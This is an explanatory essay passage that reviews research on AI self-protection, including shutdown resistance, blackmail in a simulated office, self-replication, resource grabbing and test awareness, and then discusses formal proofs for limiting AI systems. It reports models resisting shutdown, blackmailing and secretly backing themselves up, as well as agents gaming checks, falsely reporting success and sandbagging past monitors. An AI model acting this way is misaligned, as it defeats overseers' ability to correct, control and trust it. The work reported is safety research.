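According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had not been told to accept it. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the instruction was to comply even if this interfered with the task, and 2 per cent when the message gave shutdown priority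 over any other instruction.

Chin gives a different figure for Grok 4, about 90 per cent even with strong instructions to comply. The two figures may come from different versions of the test. Palisade also put the instruction in the system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave before a user writes anything. It found more resistance than when the user gave the same instruction. This is odd, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight.

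Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable if the question is whether models will obey a clear order to stop. But without such an order, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, so the tendency was not limited to one model.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar test to find out why models resist. They mainly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a stricter standard than Palisade's, counting anything except immediately running the command as a failure to comply. A model that paused to save its answers therefore failed. They changed the conditions one at a time:

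| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The team also tested o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each, and both complied every time.

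A participant in a one-week research programme run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated part of this work with Palisade's code. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs. Palisade had reported 23.4 per cent, but with such a small sample the difference could be due to chance. With the Google DeepMind team's wording, o4-mini didn't resist in any of 100 runs.

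A model that never resists in a test may still have a true rate of resistance above zero. If runs are independent and a model resists with probability $p$ on each, the chance of seeing no resistance in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. The results are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.6 per cent for o3 and 3 per cent for o4-mini in the BlueDot test. A million such sessions with Gemini could still include up to 3,000 cases of resistance.

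Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were confused about whether to prioritise the user's instruction to finish the maths problems or the instruction to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with the advance instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task, or at least not lose its work.

The model also often wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. It did so in 89 per cent of the runs where it had the advance instruction and still didn't comply. Only 16 per cent of runs fell into that group, so it disobeyed the instruction without writing down this suspicion in fewer than 2 per cent of all runs. The suspicion may not have caused the disobedience, but a model that treats the notice as part of the puzzle has a reason to look for a way round it.

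These results are good evidence against the models having a strong desire to survive. Such a desire would have given them a reason to resist after finishing the task, and a stronger one when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced. However, Palisade did find more resistance when it told models they would never run again. Both groups' results are consistent with a mild preference for survival, although Rajamanoharan and Nanda think this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

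The results are weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning. Omohundro's argument predicts that an agent will resist shutdown while it has work left and stop resisting when the work is done, and the models behaved this way. A critic of the Google DeepMind analysis similarly argued that the models may have recognised that staying on would help with the task, but cared more about explicit instructions once they had them. A Palisade researcher later said that both groups attributed the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never claimed to have found a general will to survive.

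They still disagree about how worrying this is. A member of the Google DeepMind team distinguished a model that adopts whatever goal its user gives it from one with its own goal that persists across sessions, and argued that developers could control the first kind with a standing rule that shutdown always comes first. The critic replied that a model could work out in each new session that staying on is useful, and that developers would need a separate rule for every harmful shortcut it might discover. The shutdown tests can't resolve this disagreement, because the instructions that worked named the exact behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent.

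Palisade has since run a version with a robot. Chin reports that some resistance remained even though the robot had instructions to allow shutdown.

### The simulated office

The best-known study of self-protection used a fictional company. Lynch and colleagues (2025), in work for the AI company Anthropic, gave sixteen models from several developers access to a company's invented emails. From these a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the share of runs in which models threatened to reveal the affair:

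| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

In a more extreme version, the executive was in mortal danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would save him. Most of the models would let him die when he both threatened to replace them and had aims that conflicted with theirs. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". The researchers had deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, and noted that real work usually offers other options, such as raising an objection.

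These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. They do show that models from five companies could find a harmful way to protect themselves and would use it. The models also wrote out their reasons. One, whose goal was to serve American interests, made the same inference as the chess robot, writing that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" before it turned to the affair.

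Another version of the study is harder to explain in this way. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement had the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. If a model cared only about getting the company's work done, an equally dedicated successor would do just as well, and Omohundro expected a robot with such a broad goal to let one replace it.

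Some models wrote that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others doubted that the new system had the same priorities, and a few simply stated that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. Unclear instructions are a less likely cause here than in the maths test. Chin notes that telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made such behaviour less common but did not stop it.

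The story-like setting may have contributed to the behaviour. An executive with a secret affair, an AI system with access to his email and a five o'clock deadline resemble the start of a thriller, and the fiction in a model's training data includes many stories about what a machine does in such a situation. Anthropic later found evidence for this explanation when it tried to train the behaviour away.

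Imitation may also explain why models protect one another. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggested the models had learned from human writing to protect others, or had a general aversion to harming other agents. Protecting another system doesn't help a model with its own task unless that system contributes to the task, so the argument from instrumental goals doesn't explain this behaviour well.

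### Replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs it. An agent that only saves its notes elsewhere doesn't meet this definition, though someone could use the notes to restart a similar agent.

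Most of the evidence concerns whether models can replicate themselves when instructed to. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, built agents on two models with publicly downloadable weights and told them to replicate. An agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate running copy in 50 per cent of trials, and one using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 90 per cent. In a 2025 follow-up, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. The agents already had access to their own weights and a suitable computer, so they didn't have to steal the weights or pay for the computer.

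*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested those other steps separately. It divided replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up a copy on a new computer and keeping it running. Five models were tested on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 families.

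The models could rent computers and take weights from poorly protected systems, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat. Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass is a generous standard, since an agent that needs several steps in a row may not get ten attempts at each. If an agent gets one attempt at each of four steps, with a 50 per cent chance of success each time, it completes all four about 6 per cent of the time.

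*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that by May 2026, models whose weights anyone can legally download could break into easy targets and install working copies of themselves there. The most advanced models succeeded much more often against the same targets, but they would be harder to copy. The paper points out that such a model would first have to get its own weights out of its developer's computers or recreate them, and might need specialised hardware to run.

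None of these studies shows that an agent would replicate without being asked. The chance that it would is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and a test in which researchers tell the agent to replicate measures only the second. Suppose an agent that faces replacement tries to copy itself in 2 per cent of cases. If its chance of success rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of cases that end with a new copy rises from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, even though the agent tries no more often.

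In one of the few tests in which nobody told the model to copy itself, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a goal to pursue at all costs and let it find messages saying that its developers would replace it. According to Chin, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 per cent of runs. In another test, it tried to disable its monitoring software in about 5 per cent of runs, but in fewer than 1 per cent without the strongly worded goal. Apollo was testing whether o1 could recognise and use such strategies, so these rates don't estimate how often it would use them in ordinary work.

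*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests whether agents copy themselves too much when copying is useful for their work. The agents had to keep an online service running. In one setting, the workload grew, and an agent could legitimately make some copies of itself but not too many. In the other, the agent faced termination and had to escape it without copying itself uncontrollably. The second setting was much harder, and many models never succeeded. The models that did succeed had higher scores for excess copying than they had in the first setting.

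This result is better evidence about restraint than about self-protection, because the agent's job was to keep the service available, and the service would stop if its copies did. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a similar test, in which an automated process regularly shrinks the service to free up resources. In an earlier test, the agents could keep the service available without moving to other machines, which is harder in the new one. As in the office study, agents are more likely to take the harmful option when the harmless one is removed.

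*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident in which an autonomous agent tried to coerce a person who stood in the way of its task, although nobody had threatened to shut it down. A volunteer who maintained a software library rejected the agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

The researchers then wrote a fictional version that ended with a shutdown. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator told it to shut down, but it first saved its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to take the backup down, it removed the visible request and secretly made another backup.

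Unclear instructions don't explain this behaviour well, because the agent hid what it was doing. There was also no unfinished task like those in the maths problems, because the operator was closing the project. But the researchers chose this single transcript after searching for bad behaviour, and they don't say how often the behaviour occurred. The agent's statement that it couldn't risk deletion is also the kind of thing a fictional robot would say.

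### Resources

Few studies have tested whether agents take money or computing power that nobody gave them. *The AI Scientist* (2024), by the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic collaborators, describes a minor but clear case involving an agent built to run machine-learning experiments within a time limit. When one experiment took too long, the agent tried to change its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote a program that kept starting new copies of itself until a person intervened.

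Extending the limit would give the agent more time to finish the experiment. The endless copies helped with nothing and look like an ordinary programming mistake. Someone who saw only the computer's workload might count both as attempts to gain resources, but only the extension fits Omohundro's argument.

The most serious reported case involves ROME, a coding agent that a group at the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning. According to the group's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the agent mined cryptocurrency on some of the processors intended for training and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, without being instructed to do either. The group investigated after security alerts from the training servers. It first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred over several training runs, and their times matched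 episodes in which the agent had run the relevant commands.

The developers called these events instrumental side effects of training an agent to use tools. The match in timing is good evidence that the agent's commands caused the mining. There is much less evidence that the agent mined to achieve a goal. Owning cryptocurrency doesn't raise a coding agent's score, and one would need to know whether the agent could have spent any on its tasks. Reinforcement learning makes an agent try many actions, and public code includes a lot of mining software, so the agent may have reproduced a familiar program without any plan for the proceeds.

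One could test whether an agent takes computing power because it needs it for its task by giving the agent a task that it can complete only with more computing power, and then the same task with enough power from the start. An agent that reasons instrumentally should take extra power much more often in the first case. If the agent took extra power equally often in both cases, imitation or random exploration would be the better explanation. The owners would lose the same processor time whatever the cause, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

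### What training changes

Anthropic used the office study to test whether training could remove the behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report the results and discuss the cause. They considered whether the later stages of training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but now think this unlikely because models kept improving during reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. They mostly blame a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had hardly covered models that act on their own with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations a model would fall back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction.

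Two experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Instrumental reasoning can't easily explain the difference, since changing the name doesn't change what the system would gain from sabotage. The team also trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems. This training reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

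The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas, in which an AI system turned down a chance to advance its goal by unethical means. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three tests. When the examples also had the system discuss its values and explain its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

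The team got about the same improvement from a set of examples one twenty-eighth of the size. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model, which is not in danger and has no tools, gives advice. A Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution together with positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

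According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the office test. The score is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on situations built like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. A zero is better evidence about a model that learned from advice and stories than about one trained on situations like the test.

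OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, included a honeypot, a situation that tempts a model to misbehave. A critic of the company's claims noted that misbehaviour in the honeypot fell from 55.4 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to zero for Astra. In simulations of realistic work, however, Astra misbehaved between a third and a half as often as its predecessor. The critic inferred that OpenAI had corrected particular failures without removing their cause. That would explain the difference, but any training might help most in situations similar to those it covered. A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

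Chin draws a stronger conclusion from the 2026 follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, which found new kinds of misconduct after Anthropic had dealt with blackmail. Chin thinks the same motive to defend a goal will reappear in other forms. But the new cases mostly involved moral objections. In one, researchers planned to remove a model's ability to say it withdrew consent to further training, and the agent in charge of the work disapproved.

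Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with that work secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though several often stopped or altered the work and told the team. An agent that sabotages a project to protect another model has a goal that its operators didn't give it. It may seek power or resist correction for the sake of that goal, but the sabotage isn't evidence that it wants to protect itself.

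### When models recognise a test

All these tests are less informative if models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In the office study, Claude was much more likely to blackmail someone when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning. Lynch and colleagues cite a later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent. The suppression may have had other effects too, so the rate in real use may differ from 7 per cent. But the original rate of zero clearly depended partly on the model recognising the test.

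Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have resisted shutdown partly because it took the notice for a puzzle. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted secretly in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that the situation might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. Researchers therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that models always behave worse in real use.

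The problem has grown with newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, announced in November 2026. Researchers examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations meant to expose bad behaviour. In 43 per cent of these conversations, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

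Researchers have also relied on what models write while they reason. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, for example, used this writing to find that Gemini's resistance came from the unfinished maths problems. Relying on written reasoning may become harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI responded by monitoring all external use in which the model has access to tools.

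In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

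## What a formal proof can guarantee about a limited system

A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Omohundro wanted assurance that doesn't depend on behaviour in tests, so he proposed proving that the machine running an AI system can't exceed stated limits, whatever the system tries to do. *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) gives the example of an AI system that learns human morality through reinforcement learning. Such a system might be safe, he wrote, but it is hard to see how anyone could become convinced enough to deploy it responsibly. A rigorously correct argument for its safety would be a mathematical proof.

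### How verification works

Engineers begin with a mathematical model of the machine, which describes the states it can be in and how each instruction changes them. They then write a specification, such as "the total spent is never more than the budget". Next, a person or a software tool looks for a proof, a series of steps that starts from the model and ends with the statement that the program being checked meets the specification. Finally, a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

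Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so even an AI system that nobody trusts can supply the proof. Omohundro has pointed to Metamath, a simple language for proofs. Someone wrote a Metamath checker in 350 lines of Python, few enough for a careful person to read in full. It checks about 40,000 theorems in a few seconds.

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Suppose a routine adds two 64-bit numbers. There are $2^{128}$ possible pairs, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, and a computer trying a billion per second would need around $10^{22}$ years to test them all. A proof covers every pair at once because its steps hold for any two numbers. Intel began verifying its hardware formally after a fault in the Pentium processor's division circuit forced it to write off $475 million.

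Unlike proofs, tests run the real program on a real machine, so they can reveal mistakes in the model that a proof relies on. The seL4 project, which produced one of the best-known verified programs, still runs functional and performance tests, partly because its proof relies on assumptions about how some code behaves.

The specification can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about computer-checked mathematics, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean, a widely used proof language. In this version, $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\geq3$. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0.

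People would soon discover that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. For safety, a specification that is true but weaker than its author meant is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed. In October 2026 OpenAI published 290 mathematical results together with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

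### Omohundro's four constraints

In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), Omohundro accepted that nobody could yet prove much about a system acting freely in the world. He suggested starting with systems in severely restricted surroundings, and listed four constraints that builders should be able to prove. Each one blocks something that the chess robot has a reason to do:

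| Constraint | Drive it blocks | Example of what the robot can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on specified hardware | Replication | Copy its program to other computers |
| Use only specified resources | Resource acquisition | Take over more processors or spend more money |
| Shut down in specified conditions | Self-protection | Carry on after its owners press the switch |
| Limit self-improvement so that the other constraints still hold | Self-improvement | Rewrite the code that enforces its limits |

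The constraints don't match the drives exactly. A robot with permission to use a hundred computers could fill them all with copies of itself without breaking the hardware rule. Omohundro's 2015 list includes a separate ban on autonomous replication, which would close this gap. None of the four rules stops the robot from making better use of what it already has, as long as its limits stay in place. As a general fallback, Omohundro proposed that a system shut itself down whenever anything in its environment goes outside tightly specified bounds.

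The shutdown rule needs a different kind of proof from the other three because it requires something to happen. The others only forbid things, so a machine that does nothing satisfies them. If the robot checks its off switch between actions, and no action takes longer than two seconds, it will stop within about two seconds of someone pressing the switch. This guarantee fails if even one action can run forever, so the builder also has to prove that every action ends or add a timer that interrupts it.

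Engineers can state all four constraints precisely, which is not true of every safety property. In an online discussion of Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, one reader's example of a basic safety property was refusing to help terrorists spread viruses. Another replied that nobody knows how to define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" as a mathematical condition on a program's inputs and outputs. Omohundro answered that coarse constraints are fairly simple to specify and are enough to prevent the very worst outcomes. Whether he is right depends on how much harm a system can do while obeying the constraints.

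### A proof about a budget

Suppose an agent has a budget of $B = 100$ dollars. It can't pay for anything directly and has to send each request to a guard, a small program that keeps a running total $u$ of what the agent has used. The total starts at 0. When the agent asks for an action that costs $c$, the guard permits it only if

$$u + c \leq B,$$

and then adds $c$ to the total. Otherwise it refuses and leaves the total as it was.

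One can prove by induction that the total never exceeds the budget. Let $u_n$ be the total after $n$ requests.

- At the start, $u_0 = 0$, which is no more than $B$.
- Suppose that $u_n \leq B$ after some number of requests. If the guard refuses the next one, then $u_{n+1} = u_n \leq B$. If it permits the request, then $u_{n+1} = u_n + c$, and the guard has just checked that this is at most $B$.

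The total starts within the budget, and no request can raise it above the budget, so it always stays within the budget.

This proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its requests, so it applies to a chess robot, a language model and a program that makes requests at random.

However, the builder cares about the money spent, which can differ from the total $u$ that the theorem limits. Suppose $u$ is 90 and the agent requests an action that costs −50, such as a refund for something it never bought. The guard permits it and lowers $u$ to 40, so the agent can then spend another 60. The theorem still holds because $u$ never exceeded 100, but the agent has spent 150. The guard should also refuse negative costs.

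The proof also assumes ordinary arithmetic, which computers don't quite follow. If the guard stores each number in 8 bits, it can count only from 0 to 255 before starting again at 0. With the total at 90, a request for 200 gives a sum of 290, which the machine records as 34. Since 34 is less than 100, the guard permits the purchase. The builder can prevent this by comparing $c$ with $B-u$ instead. That difference is 10, so the guard refuses the request. The two tests are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but not on this machine, so a sound proof must model the machine's arithmetic.

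Timing can cause a similar failure. Suppose the total is 60 and two requests for 30 arrive together. If the guard checks both before it updates the total, it approves both, because each alone would bring the total to 90, which is within the budget. The agent's total spending then reaches 120. The induction relies on the guard handling one request at a time.

Even a perfect guard doesn't prevent every harm. Ten dollars may be enough to send somebody a threatening letter or rent a computer for an attack. The agent could also persuade a person to spend their own money, or do damage without spending anything. Ten agents, each with its own guard, could spend 1,000 dollars between them. If the agent can edit the guard, the theorem no longer applies, so the budget limit depends on the limit on self-improvement. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent is useful, since a guard that refused every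 request would satisfy it.

### Why no method works for every program

Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that nobody can write a program that can examine any AI system and report correctly whether it is safe. Suppose a program $H$ could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop. One could then write a program $D$ that reads the text of a program and uses $H$ to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If $H$ reports that it stops, $D$ runs forever, and if $H$ reports that it doesn't, $D$ stops. When $D$ is given its own text, $H$'s report is wrong in either case. So $H$ can't exist, and the task it was meant to perform is known as the halting problem.

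Deciding whether a program is safe is at least as hard as the halting problem. Given any program $P$ and input $x$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ on $x$ in a sealed simulation and overspends its budget if the simulation ever stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when $P$ stops on $x$. A method that could predict overspending for every program would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs compute, unless every program has the property or none does.

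These theorems assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so one could in principle check them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states.

None of this prevents proofs about particular programs. The proof for the budget guard takes only a few lines. A builder can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof, and so doesn't have to judge every program that anyone might write. This policy rejects some safe programs because the checker can't confirm that they are safe, so a refusal isn't evidence of danger. The search for a proof may also go on forever, so the builder has to decide when to give up. If nobody can prove anything about most useful AI systems, the policy will exclude most of them. Putting a guard around the agent avoids much of this loss, because nobody has to understand the agent to prove that the guard works.

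In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee turned this policy into a working method called proof-carrying code. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a visiting program may read only its own part of the memory. A programmer sends machine code with a proof attached. The owner's computer works out from the code what needs proving, checks the proof, and runs the code only if the proof is correct. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an operating system passes on.

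The owner has to trust only the policy, the model of the machine and the program that checks the proof, not the programmer, the programmer's tools or the network. If somebody alters the code on its way, the proof will usually fail the check, and if it still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

### Checking every layer

In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that would defeat a proof about source code. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. The attacker first changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker also makes the compiler add both changes whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker compiles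 and installs this version, then restores the original source code. From then on, compiling the clean source code produces a compromised compiler, which adds the secret password to the Unix login program.

Omohundro concluded that the security hole could remain even if someone proved the source code of both Unix and the compiler correct. He therefore wanted formal methods at every level of a system, based on a proof checker simple enough that people could check it themselves.

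A proof about a program's machine code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes such a proof for a program on the kind of processor found in most PCs and servers. The proof covers every run of the program from the moment Linux starts it, but relies on many assumptions, including that the processor is one specific model, that Linux doesn't refuse the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash during startup, before it reaches its main part.

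*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows what can go wrong in the software a proof relies on and in code the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, but lean-zip's proofs cover the compression method too. For the essay, a Claude agent attacked the program with its proofs removed. In 105 million trial runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

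The agent did find two other faults. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no proofs, and a 156-byte file could crash it if the size listed for its contents was several exabytes. The more serious fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $n+24$. If the size listed in a file was $2^{64}-1$, the largest number the machine could hold, the sum wrapped round to 23, just as 290 became 34 in the 8-bit guard. The program then tried to read a huge amount of data into 23 bytes of space.

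Proof checkers can have faults too. In July 2026, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed an error that would have let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved, even a false one. Their September release fixed three more such errors, which they found by having AI search for attacks. Omohundro's remark that proof checkers are short and easy to write is truer of Metamath than of Lean. Using two independent checkers helps, and one alternative to Lean's own checker didn't have the July error. But a researcher showed that a single proof could exploit both that error and a different one in the alternative checker.

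An honest mathematician is very unlikely to come across such an error by accident, but an AI system that gains something when a checker accepts its proof has a reason to look for one. A milder form of this has already happened in a project where AI agents wrote and verified security software. The agents tried to get round weak checks and then reported success.

### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

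The standard example of a large verified program is seL4, the core, or kernel, of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which parts of memory, so it enforces the kind of limits Omohundro wanted. Its proof, completed in 2009, shows that the C code always does what a more abstract description of the kernel requires. One consequence is that the kernel never crashes.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of C it covered. The whole project took around 25 person-years. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

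CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Researchers tested it by generating random C programs and checking whether compilers translated them correctly. They found translation errors in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found none in its latest version. The faults they had found in it earlier were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

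Both projects support Omohundro's view that proof works for programs of this size. They also show why few companies copied them. At seL4's rate, verifying a million-line program would take more than 3,000 person-years, and many programs in everyday use are larger.

Companies have so far used the method mostly for small components where mistakes would be serious. A June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers (2026) gives examples. Amazon uses verified code to protect individuals' privacy in a service for analysing shared data. A custom tool converts the Lean code into the version that runs, so users have to trust that tool as well as the proof. Microsoft is verifying its main cryptography library, and the proofs cover the code as Microsoft's engineers ordinarily write it.

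### Proofs written by AI

In February 2026, the creator of Lean argued in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that cost had always been the obstacle to proof and that AI was removing it. Three months later, Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, still described verified code as too expensive for most production software. Evidence since then favours the more optimistic view, at least for writing proofs.

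Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers (*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, early 2026). It proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

By July, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs that do several things at once. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) describe the experiment in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They removed the existing proofs and gave the agent no access to them or to the internet. A checker examined each attempt and returned the exact point of any failure, and the agent could retry up to 30 times. It took about 380 hours of model time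 and proved 79 per cent of the lemmas at the first attempt. Experts can need hours or days to prove a single difficult lemma.

People already knew that those lemmas were true and had divided the theory into thousands of manageable steps. That planning was a large part of the original work, so the result doesn't mean that an AI system could have built Iris in 16 days. Kan and colleagues also gave the agent 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved them all in under two hours, although most of the ideas already existed in the original version of Iris.

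Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work on existing software that wasn't written with proof in mind. With the company Theorem, Anthropic's researchers took 123 widely used open-source libraries and converted their existing fuzz tests into specifications. Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. The matching theorems state that the program doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes, not just the inputs tested. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the theorems also exclude memory errors and failed internal checks.

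According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. No one will read it, so confidence in the result depends entirely on the checker, the model of the machine and the specifications.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look stronger than it is, because its theorems guarantee much less. A library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy them. They also apply to versions of the libraries for RISC-V processors, while most people run these libraries on other processors. Even so, a single project covered 123 libraries, and before 2026 a proof of this kind for just one of them would have been a major task for experts.

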